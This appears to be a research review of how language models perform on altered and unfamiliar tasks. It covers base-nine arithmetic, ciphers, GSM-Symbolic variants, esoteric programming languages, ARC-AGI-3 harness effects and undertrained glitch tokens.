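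The researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service and had a small language model replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then made a third set by shuffling the words of the altered sentences. The decoding steps are the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones. It also reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence, but 53% when it was not.

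McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way language models learn. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output explains the coded text. The second measures how common the output is as text, which should not matter for a cipher because only one output fits. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also assigns some weight to wrong outputs.

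Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded word is "jungle". The model gives the coded letters a probability of 0.9 if the word is "jungle" and 0.01 if it is "bridge". Given the sentence so far, "jungle" has a probability of 0.0001 and "bridge" has a probability of 0.02. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.00009 for "jungle" and 0.0002 for "bridge", so the model favors the wrong word. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, it would give the coded letters zero probability if the word were "bridge", and the higher probability of "bridge" in the sentence would not matter.

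This explains why many mistakes read so well. For example, GPT-4 decoded the opening of one message, "Well, it was not exactly planned", as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it multiplied these two numbers, not that it actually does. They mostly asked for an immediate answer, so their results show which inputs are harder for GPT-4, not which ones it can't handle.

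### Changing names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, and its questions may well have ended up in training data. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores were noticeably lower than on the original questions for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3, but only negligibly lower for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine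 logical reasoning.

The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart by chance alone. The expected gap is smaller in practice, because some questions are easy enough for a model to get right every time, but chance can still explain gaps of 12 or 15 points.

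Small drops may also be noise. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 original questions right and 80 of their altered versions. If it got both right in 78 pairs, it solved only the original in seven pairs and only the altered version in two. The difference of 5 points comes from these nine pairs. If each had been equally likely to favor either version, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur 18% of the time.

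Nearly all the models did worse on the new questions, but this may not tell us much, because they all took the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model's score would fall.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested both possibilities by running 20 of the open models again. For each model, they estimated the probability p of a correct answer with

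log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₖ,

where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and uₖ is the difficulty of template k. Including uₖ matters because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. β₁ then measures the effect of altering a question. It was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models.

Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-ten logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question. A question with 44 and 58 scores about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. When they included this measure in the formula, the effect of altering the question was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

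For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats. In two of these formats, the model wrote a short Python function and a computer did the arithmetic. A drop that depends on the prompt format or the size of the numbers is weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

However, a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no drop, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. If altering the questions had no effect on any model, about one of the 20 tests would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Eight did, so some of these models probably had real difficulty with the variants, even if some of that difficulty was with arithmetic.

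### Adding a clause that doesn't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result from a different change, adding a remark that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

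All the models tested did worse on problems with the extra remark. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. The noise in the other test is far too small to explain these drops. In a further experiment, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. This hardly helped several of the stronger models, although some weaker ones improved a great deal.

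The kiwi mistake seems to come from a learned habit of using every number in the question. It isn't a memorised answer, because a model that followed the solution to the unaltered problem would have ignored the five small kiwis and got 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly suggest that the training data contained many problems in which remarks like the one about the small kiwis called for subtraction.

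That habit is reasonable in a school exercise, where numbers are rarely irrelevant. A tester can find out how flexible it is by pairing the kiwi problem with one in which five kiwis were rotten and Oliver threw them away, so that the answer is 185. A model that ignores every final remark would solve the first problem and fail the second, so only the two together test whether it can tell a relevant remark from an irrelevant one. The tester could also tell the model that some information may be irrelevant, to see whether it was following the usual convention of such exercises.

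### Famous puzzles with nothing left to solve

In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides himself. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings, because he has to bring the goat back once. If the farmer has only a goat, and the boat holds them both, the answer is a single crossing. Similarly, a tester can take the question of whether a kilogram of steel weighs more than a kilogram of feathers and change it to two kilograms of feathers, so that "they weigh the same" is no longer the right answer.

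These edits reveal what kind of mistake a model has made. A wrong sum in base nine could come from a slip in carrying, but an answer of 89 would suggest that the model added in base ten, since base nine has no digit 9. If a farmer has only a goat to take across the river and the model's plan includes a return trip for the goat, that step almost certainly comes from the original puzzle. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made puzzles longer instead, which doesn't identify mistakes in this way because there is no famous wrong answer for the model to repeat.

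Even then, the model may have failed in different ways. It may not have noticed the edit, or it may have noticed and still followed the familiar solution. Two additional questions, each in a new conversation, can help to separate these. One asks the model to list the conditions of the edited puzzle. The other presents the same task in unfamiliar words, for instance with a courier who has to take one parcel across a canal. If the model fails the edited puzzle in its famous wording, the results suggest the following:

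| Lists the edited conditions correctly | Solves the version in unfamiliar words | Likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It overlooked the edit |
| Yes | Yes | It took in the edit but followed the famous solution |
| Yes | No | It can't do the reasoning |

The separate conversations matter because listing the conditions first could draw the model's attention to the edit. But they also make the evidence less direct, since a model may read the conditions more carefully when asked only to list them.

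Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws an object upside down, along with a straight line at the top of the canvas. In some drawings, GPT-4 correctly flipped the line to the bottom but left the house or penguin the right way up. It had evidently understood the instruction, since it applied it to the line, but it still drew the familiar object in its usual orientation.

A model may also assume that the user has made a mistake. Someone who asks how a farmer can get a goat across a river may have forgotten the wolf and the cabbage, and a reply that points this out and answers both versions deserves credit. A tester can state that the wording is exact, but as with nonsense questions, this warning makes the edit easier to spot. Some puzzles with the warning should therefore be unedited, so that a model can't do well by calling every puzzle trivial.

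### Harder or only less familiar

A drop in accuracy on an altered problem may only mean that the problem is harder, though researchers often take it as evidence of memorisation. Wu and colleagues admit that base-nine sums have more digits on average than base-ten ones. In another of their tasks, the model must name a particular note in a well-known tune, in the usual key or a different one. For a different key, a musician might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added further conditions to a problem about the price of a phone call, they also added steps, so the fall in accuracy there shows little about familiarity.

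The best control is another altered version that is more common but no easier. Programmers use base eight far more than base nine, even though base eight is further from base ten. If difficulty or distance from base ten caused the drop, GPT-4 should have done about as badly in base eight as in base nine. With a plain request, it scored 82.3% in base eight and 23.4% in base nine.

McCoy and colleagues found an even clearer case with shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two should be no harder than a shift of three, but shifts of one and three are common in text about ciphers, because a shift of one is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

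The same idea can be tested with sorting. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. The difficulty of sorting backwards doesn't seem to explain this gap, because GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber those of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, while the two orders for numbers are about equally common. Accuracy therefore fell sharply only when the reverse order was much rarer in the text.

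The altered task may also have less likely answers, and GPT-4 is less accurate on those whether or not the task is altered. McCoy and colleagues controlled for this when they compared (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. Given the same inputs, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time with the first formula and never with the second. The researchers then chose different inputs for each formula so that the correct answers were the same, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

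These controls make a strong case that frequency matters, but it can help in more than one way. A model may have memorised particular answers or had more practice with one version of a method. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could conceivably have seen every such sum in base ten. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten, compared with 14.6% in base nine. It can hardly have memorised so many sums, so practice with the base-ten method is a better explanation.

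Practice affects people's performance too. Someone who has always added in base ten will be slow and make mistakes in base nine, but nobody concludes that they don't understand addition. Wu and colleagues expect that people would catch up given enough time, but didn't test this. A control could give people the same items with and without a time limit, and test models both with immediate answers and with a long chain of thought.

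Among existing results, those with worked examples come closest to such a test. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap in base eight disappeared. Much of the original drop was therefore due to elicitation. The remaining gap of about 11 points in base nine was shrinking slowly by the time 16 examples were used, so more examples alone would probably not have closed it.

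Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the altered ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. A 60-point drop shows that a score depended heavily on the usual conditions, but the remaining accuracy also needs an explanation.

### Which gaps have closed

Some of the gaps that these early studies found disappeared with the first models trained to reason at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview some of their earlier tasks. One was to form a word from either the first letters of a list of words, a common exercise, or the second letters, an uncommon one.

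| | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Word from first letters | 76% | 100% |
| Word from second letters | 3% | 99.9% |
| Cipher, likely sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Cipher, unlikely sentences | 13% | 47% |

The gap between first and second letters almost disappeared. On the cipher, scores rose for both likely and unlikely sentences, but the gap between them grew from 38 to 45 points. Training for reasoning greatly improved performance, but performance still depended on how probable the text was.

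Scores near 100% can also hide a remaining difference. On the original sorting task, o1-preview did about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order. When McCoy and colleagues used only words beginning with "i", which meant comparing later letters, o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to work with second letters, the less familiar version, than with first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same.

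The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated new programs and asked models to work out their output for given inputs. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did well when the prompt supplied every value. This suggests they can follow an unfamiliar program, but the programs kept Python's normal rules, so the results don't show how the models would perform on ThonPy.

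Długosz and colleagues published their retest in 2026, but they used the open models from the original study and left out the problems with irrelevant remarks. These retests therefore don't show how well the leading models of 2026 do on base-nine sums or the kiwi problem. Testing this would require new items, since the old ones have been public for years. The harness should also prevent the model from running code, because a program can easily convert numbers between bases.

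### Altered rules and causal "what if" questions

Wu and colleagues call their altered tasks "counterfactual", but the word has a stricter meaning in the study of causes. There, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In a question about base nine, by contrast, the model has to apply a stated rule and work out the result.

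Suppose a caterer charges £10 a tray plus a fixed delivery fee, and three trays cost £35. What would five trays have cost? The first step is to infer the unstated fee from the original order, which gives £35 − £30 = £5. The second is to change the number of trays while keeping the fee, and the third is to calculate the new total, £55. If the question had stated the fee, only a calculation with a new number would remain. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many benchmarks described as counterfactual omit the first step in this way and so overestimate models' ability to reason counterfactually.

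Matched pairs of problems measured the effect of hiding a value. Both versions used the same program, but one stated the value and the other gave only an earlier result from which to infer it. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when the value was hidden, even for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and most errors came from inferring it. The hidden version requires an additional step, so this drop isn't evidence of memorisation. Some problems also fit several hidden values, and the model then has to give every possible answer.

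Historical and scientific "what if" questions are much less tightly defined. WhatIfBench, a benchmark from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), contains 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single right answer, so replies are scored on how well they explain the consequences.

GPT-5.4 judges each reply in two parts. It first breaks the reply into claims and the causal links between them, and checks whether the text supports each link. It then grades the reply against criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the important mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 52.0%.

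These percentages can't be compared with the drops in the altered-rule studies. WhatIfBench has no matched questions about things that really happened, so a score of 64.6% doesn't show how much the imaginary premise lowered the model's performance. A model might lose as many points when explaining the actual spread of smartphones. The first half of the score measures how clearly a reply states its causal links, and the benchmark's designers warn that it does not fully judge whether those links are true. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check on the ranking.

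## Languages and environments scarce in the training data

Base-nine arithmetic changes one rule and leaves the rest of the problem familiar. A tester can also keep the whole problem and change the language of the answer. In EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra published in March 2026 and revised in May, models have to solve ordinary programming problems in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as puzzles or jokes:

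- Brainfuck has only eight commands. They move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell by one, repeat a passage, and read or print a character.
- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and symbols such as ">" and "v" set the direction in which the computer reads them.
- Whitespace has instructions much like those of a simple calculator, but each instruction is a sequence of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
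- Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays, in which flattering adjectives stand for positive values and insults for negative ones.

In principle, each of these languages can express any computation that Python can, so every problem has a solution in all five. The 80 problems are divided evenly into four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to classic algorithms such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each prompt contains the problem and a guide to the language, roughly 80 to 140 lines long. One of the researchers used these guides to write working programs for most of the problems, but the team did not test how well other people would do.

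Reading two integers and printing their sum takes one line in Python but a lot of work in Brainfuck, which reads input characters one at a time and stores each one as a number. One model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character with the resulting code. Given the input "5 7", this program reads the "5" (code 53) and the space (code 32), then prints "U" (code 85). A correct program has to skip the space, convert digits into numbers, handle minus signs and convert the sum back into digits.

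### Near-zero scores without tools

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one problem in each language. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4, which solved nine problems in Befunge-98. In the esoteric languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest level, and none solved any in Whitespace.

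More attempts and more examples helped little. Given eight tries at each Befunge-98 problem, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of them at least once, compared with 5.0% on a single try. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. The most effective method ran each program, showed the model the results and let it revise the program up to five times. Scores stayed low even though this feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, which would have let a program pass by recognising the inputs and printing stored answers.

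A few successes may have come from copying. The Brainfuck guide contains a program that prints "Hello World", the task in the first of the 80 problems. Sharma and Chopra write that the solved examples did not reveal solutions to scored problems, but the examples they list have the same names and numbers as problems in the benchmark. If those problems counted towards the score, a model could have reached 3.8% by copying three programs.

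No model scored above zero in Whitespace, even with three solved examples to copy, so these failures need another explanation. The interpreter, the software that runs the programs, rejected every reply before running it. Models often added visible text, such as an English introduction or the marks that chatbots put around code. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers can reproduce a Whitespace program exactly, and found that telling models to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks did not stop the extra text. They attribute the failures to the scarcity of Whitespace in training data. However, they describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters, so their interpreter was apparently stricter than the language requires. A more lenient interpreter might not have run these replies correctly either, since the spaces in an English introduction would count as instructions.

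### The same problems with files and tools

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tests coding agents on the same problems, leaving out the language Unlambda. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it edit files and run programs. The table shows the share of the 80 problems that each agent solved.

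| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

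GPT-5.4 took both tests with the same reasoning setting, so extra training probably doesn't explain its rise from near zero to near 100%. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 solved most of the Whitespace problems in the second study, so the zeros in the first were due much more to how the models had to deliver their programs than to any inability to write Whitespace.

Several things changed between the two studies. The agents could store a program in a file, separate from anything they wrote about it, and run it on their own inputs as often as they liked. They could submit three programs per problem, and after each submission they learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed, which was less feedback than in the first study. They also worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept their files, so a tool they built for one problem could help with the next. The 80 results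 are therefore not independent, but Sharma and colleagues calculated their uncertainty ranges as if they were. Two further sessions did produce much the same ranking.

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program, called a generator, to produce the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck and passed all six tests. A generator can insert a reliable routine, such as one for printing a number, wherever the program needs it, which leaves far less room for mistakes than writing thousands of plus and minus signs by hand.

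To find out how much this method contributed, Sharma and colleagues forbade it in one version of the test and had the agents write their generators in other languages in two more. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 27 | 29 |
| With a generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| With a generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
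| With a generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |

GPT-5.4 had solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the first study. With the new harness, it solved 29 without generators and 79 with them. Any familiar programming language seems to work for writing the generators. Banning generators made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents had not needed them.

Weaker agents gained nothing from written advice to build a generator, but two of them improved greatly with a small library of Python code based on Opus's work. The library contained general routines, such as one that prints a number in decimal, but no solutions to the problems. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, up from 12 and the same number as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, up from 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such routines but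 not build them. But Opus had developed the routines while solving the same 80 problems, so the library may suit those problems better than new ones.

Giving agents more chances to run their programs helped only those that were already making progress. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used, so it didn't succeed simply by writing more.

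The first study shows that models of early 2026 could rarely write a working program in these languages within a single reply, even with a guide and a few chances to revise. In a workshop version, Sharma and Chopra went further and concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable genuine learning. That is hard to maintain as a general limit on adaptation, because GPT-5.4 later solved nearly every problem without any solved examples. The second study shows what a model can do with tools and a workspace. It does not show that the model became fluent in Brainfuck, since a generator moves most of the work into Python. But the agent still has to understand exactly what each Brainfuck command does, or its generator will produce faulty programs. Using a generator does not imply that the model cannot program, since human programmers use compilers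 for the same reason.

### Rare or merely awkward

If rarity in training data determined how hard these languages are, languages with fewer GitHub projects should have lower scores. The last column gives the average score of the six agents.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best score without agent tools | Average agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 84% |
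| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 48% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48% |

Neither column of scores follows the project counts. Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects as Whitespace, but the agents found it far harder. The design of the languages explains this better. Whitespace has instructions for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, so an agent that can write the invisible characters has little else to overcome. In Brainfuck, a programmer has to build all of these operations from instructions that add or subtract one.

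Sharma and Chopra also cite GPT-5.4's errors as evidence for the scarcity explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs ran but many gave wrong output, while in the other three languages 70–100% failed before running. They describe this as a difference between scarce languages and even scarcer ones. But Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, so their grouping matches the errors but not the project counts.

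They also point out that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and discovered new algorithms, so difficulty alone should not bring scores down to almost zero. This is a good answer to the objection that the 80 problems are too hard, but the perfect scores in Python had already ruled that out. It does not show whether scores are low because the languages are rare or because they are awkward to use, since both are properties of the language rather than the problem.

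The comparison between the five languages is also limited because all of them are extremely rare compared with Python, and at that level a difference of a hundred projects may not matter. Scarcity could still account for much of the gap between Python and all five.

Ordinary programming languages, which are not designed to be awkward, provide some evidence that familiarity itself affects performance. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compares five recent models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml on problems of matched difficulty. In the less familiar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile, and sometimes wrote a Python version first. However, the Rust and OCaml compilers reject many mistakes that Python would reveal only when the program runs, so their strictness may explain some of these failures.

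Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a firm causal claim would require an artificial language, with researchers controlling both its complexity and the amount of training data. For example, researchers could invent two languages, one convenient to program in and one as awkward as Brainfuck, and train copies of an open model on 100, 10,000 or a million programs in each. The improvement with more programs would measure the effect of scarcity, and any gap between the two languages at the same number of programs would measure the effect of awkwardness.

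### Learning a language from scratch

A tester who invents a language does not have to estimate how much of it a model has seen. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a private programming language and gives the model a list of the language's symbols, one example program with its output, and a problem to solve, but no manual. The model can run up to 50 programs and see what each prints. The benchmark has six tasks of increasing difficulty, with five versions of each. The first task requires only matching a pattern in the example, while the sixth requires language features that the example does not contain.

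A model has to design useful experiments to do well on EsoBench's harder tasks. If it changes one symbol and the output changes from 3 to 4, it has learned something about that symbol, but if it changes five at once, it may not know which one mattered. A model that would program well with a manual could therefore still fail EsoBench. To separate these abilities, a tester could give the model the full manual in some runs. If it then solved nearly everything, its difficulty was in discovering the rules, not applying them.

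In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues also tested whether models can learn a human language from documentation. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and had them translate new sentences. They scored each translation by how many short strings of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

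A model could score well on this test without learning the grammar, by finding similar examples in the book and swapping words. Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested the parts of the grammar book separately and found that almost all the benefit came from its translated example sentences, not its explanations. A better test would use sentences that require a rule the book explains but none of its examples illustrate.

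### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the model isn't told the rules or the goal. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions. It has to discover by acting which cells form an object, what each action does and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. A model's score compares its number of actions with this baseline, so it depends on how efficiently the model plays as well as on whether it wins. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on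 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on ARC Prize's unpublished games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI then examined how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

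OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning between actions, and it replaced older text with a summary when the record became too long (which it calls compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly.

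Other developers changed the harness much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes the rules it suspects as a program, checks them against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. They report 95.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, a figure ARC Prize has not verified. They also replayed any game on which the model scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which favours high scores.

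In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features its maker designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
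|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in March | Official | Unpublished | about 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Unpublished | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The harness can also matter more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than on the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum setting.

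Which score is more relevant depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because it doesn't take away memory that the model normally has. The human players could also remember what they had been thinking.

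On the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. In its notes on the games, it invented a shorthand for objects, positions and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another experiment, where it could also run code, it wrote separate programs for each game, including one that searched for routes through a maze and another that modelled moving guards. Much like the Brainfuck generators, these programs turned an unfamiliar problem into one that the model could handle in a familiar language.

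No later verified score appears to exceed Astra's. EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two figures on 28 October. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Newer models may also do better on the Standard harness. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra on several other benchmarks.

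ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. The games are also less novel than they were in March. Anyone can play the public ones, so companies could have trained their models on those or on similar games. Such a model would still have to work out the rules of each unpublished game, but it would already have been trained on similar kinds of rules.

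## Rare tokens, spelling and meaningless text

Brainfuck is an unfamiliar language, but its plus signs and brackets are tokens that models have seen many times. Other inputs are unusual because they contain tokens the model has hardly ever seen. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found a set of such tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute".

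### Tokens that training left out

Developers build a tokeniser separately from the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. GPT-2 and GPT-3 each have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Any string that is common enough in the tokeniser's text gets its own token, and so do the fragments merged to form it. For example, both "TheNitromeFan" and its fragment "TheNitrome" became tokens.

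The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings start out random, and the model learns useful values for a token from the texts in which it appears. If a string was common in the text used to build the tokeniser but is missing from the model's training data, its token has an almost untrained embedding.

This probably happened to "SolidGoldMagikarp". Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced it and several other usernames to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. The readers suggest this made their usernames common in the text used to build the tokeniser, and that OpenAI later filtered such comments out of the training data. When asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT wrote "182", which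 may mean that a few of the comments stayed in the training data.

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens while grouping similar embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept appearing, because many of them lay close to the average of all the embeddings. They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. They retested the few thousand it failed to repeat on ChatGPT, which failed on 374 of them.

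Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of these tokens as merely confusing. Many were word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so caused much stranger behaviour. GPT-3 claimed not to hear the user, spelled out unrelated words or replied with insults. Some replies varied even at a temperature of zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors could change which one the model produced.

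### Finding undertrained tokens automatically

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these tokens from a model's embeddings. Many models have one set of embeddings for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Weight decay, a common training setting, steadily shrinks the model's weights, so the reading embedding of a token that never appears in training ends up close to zero. In these models, Land and Bartolo look for unusually short reading embeddings.

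Other models use a single set for both purposes. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that would have been wrong predictions. A token that is never the right prediction only ever gets pushed down, so the embeddings of all such tokens come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a vector u, and compare each token's embedding e with it:

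distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

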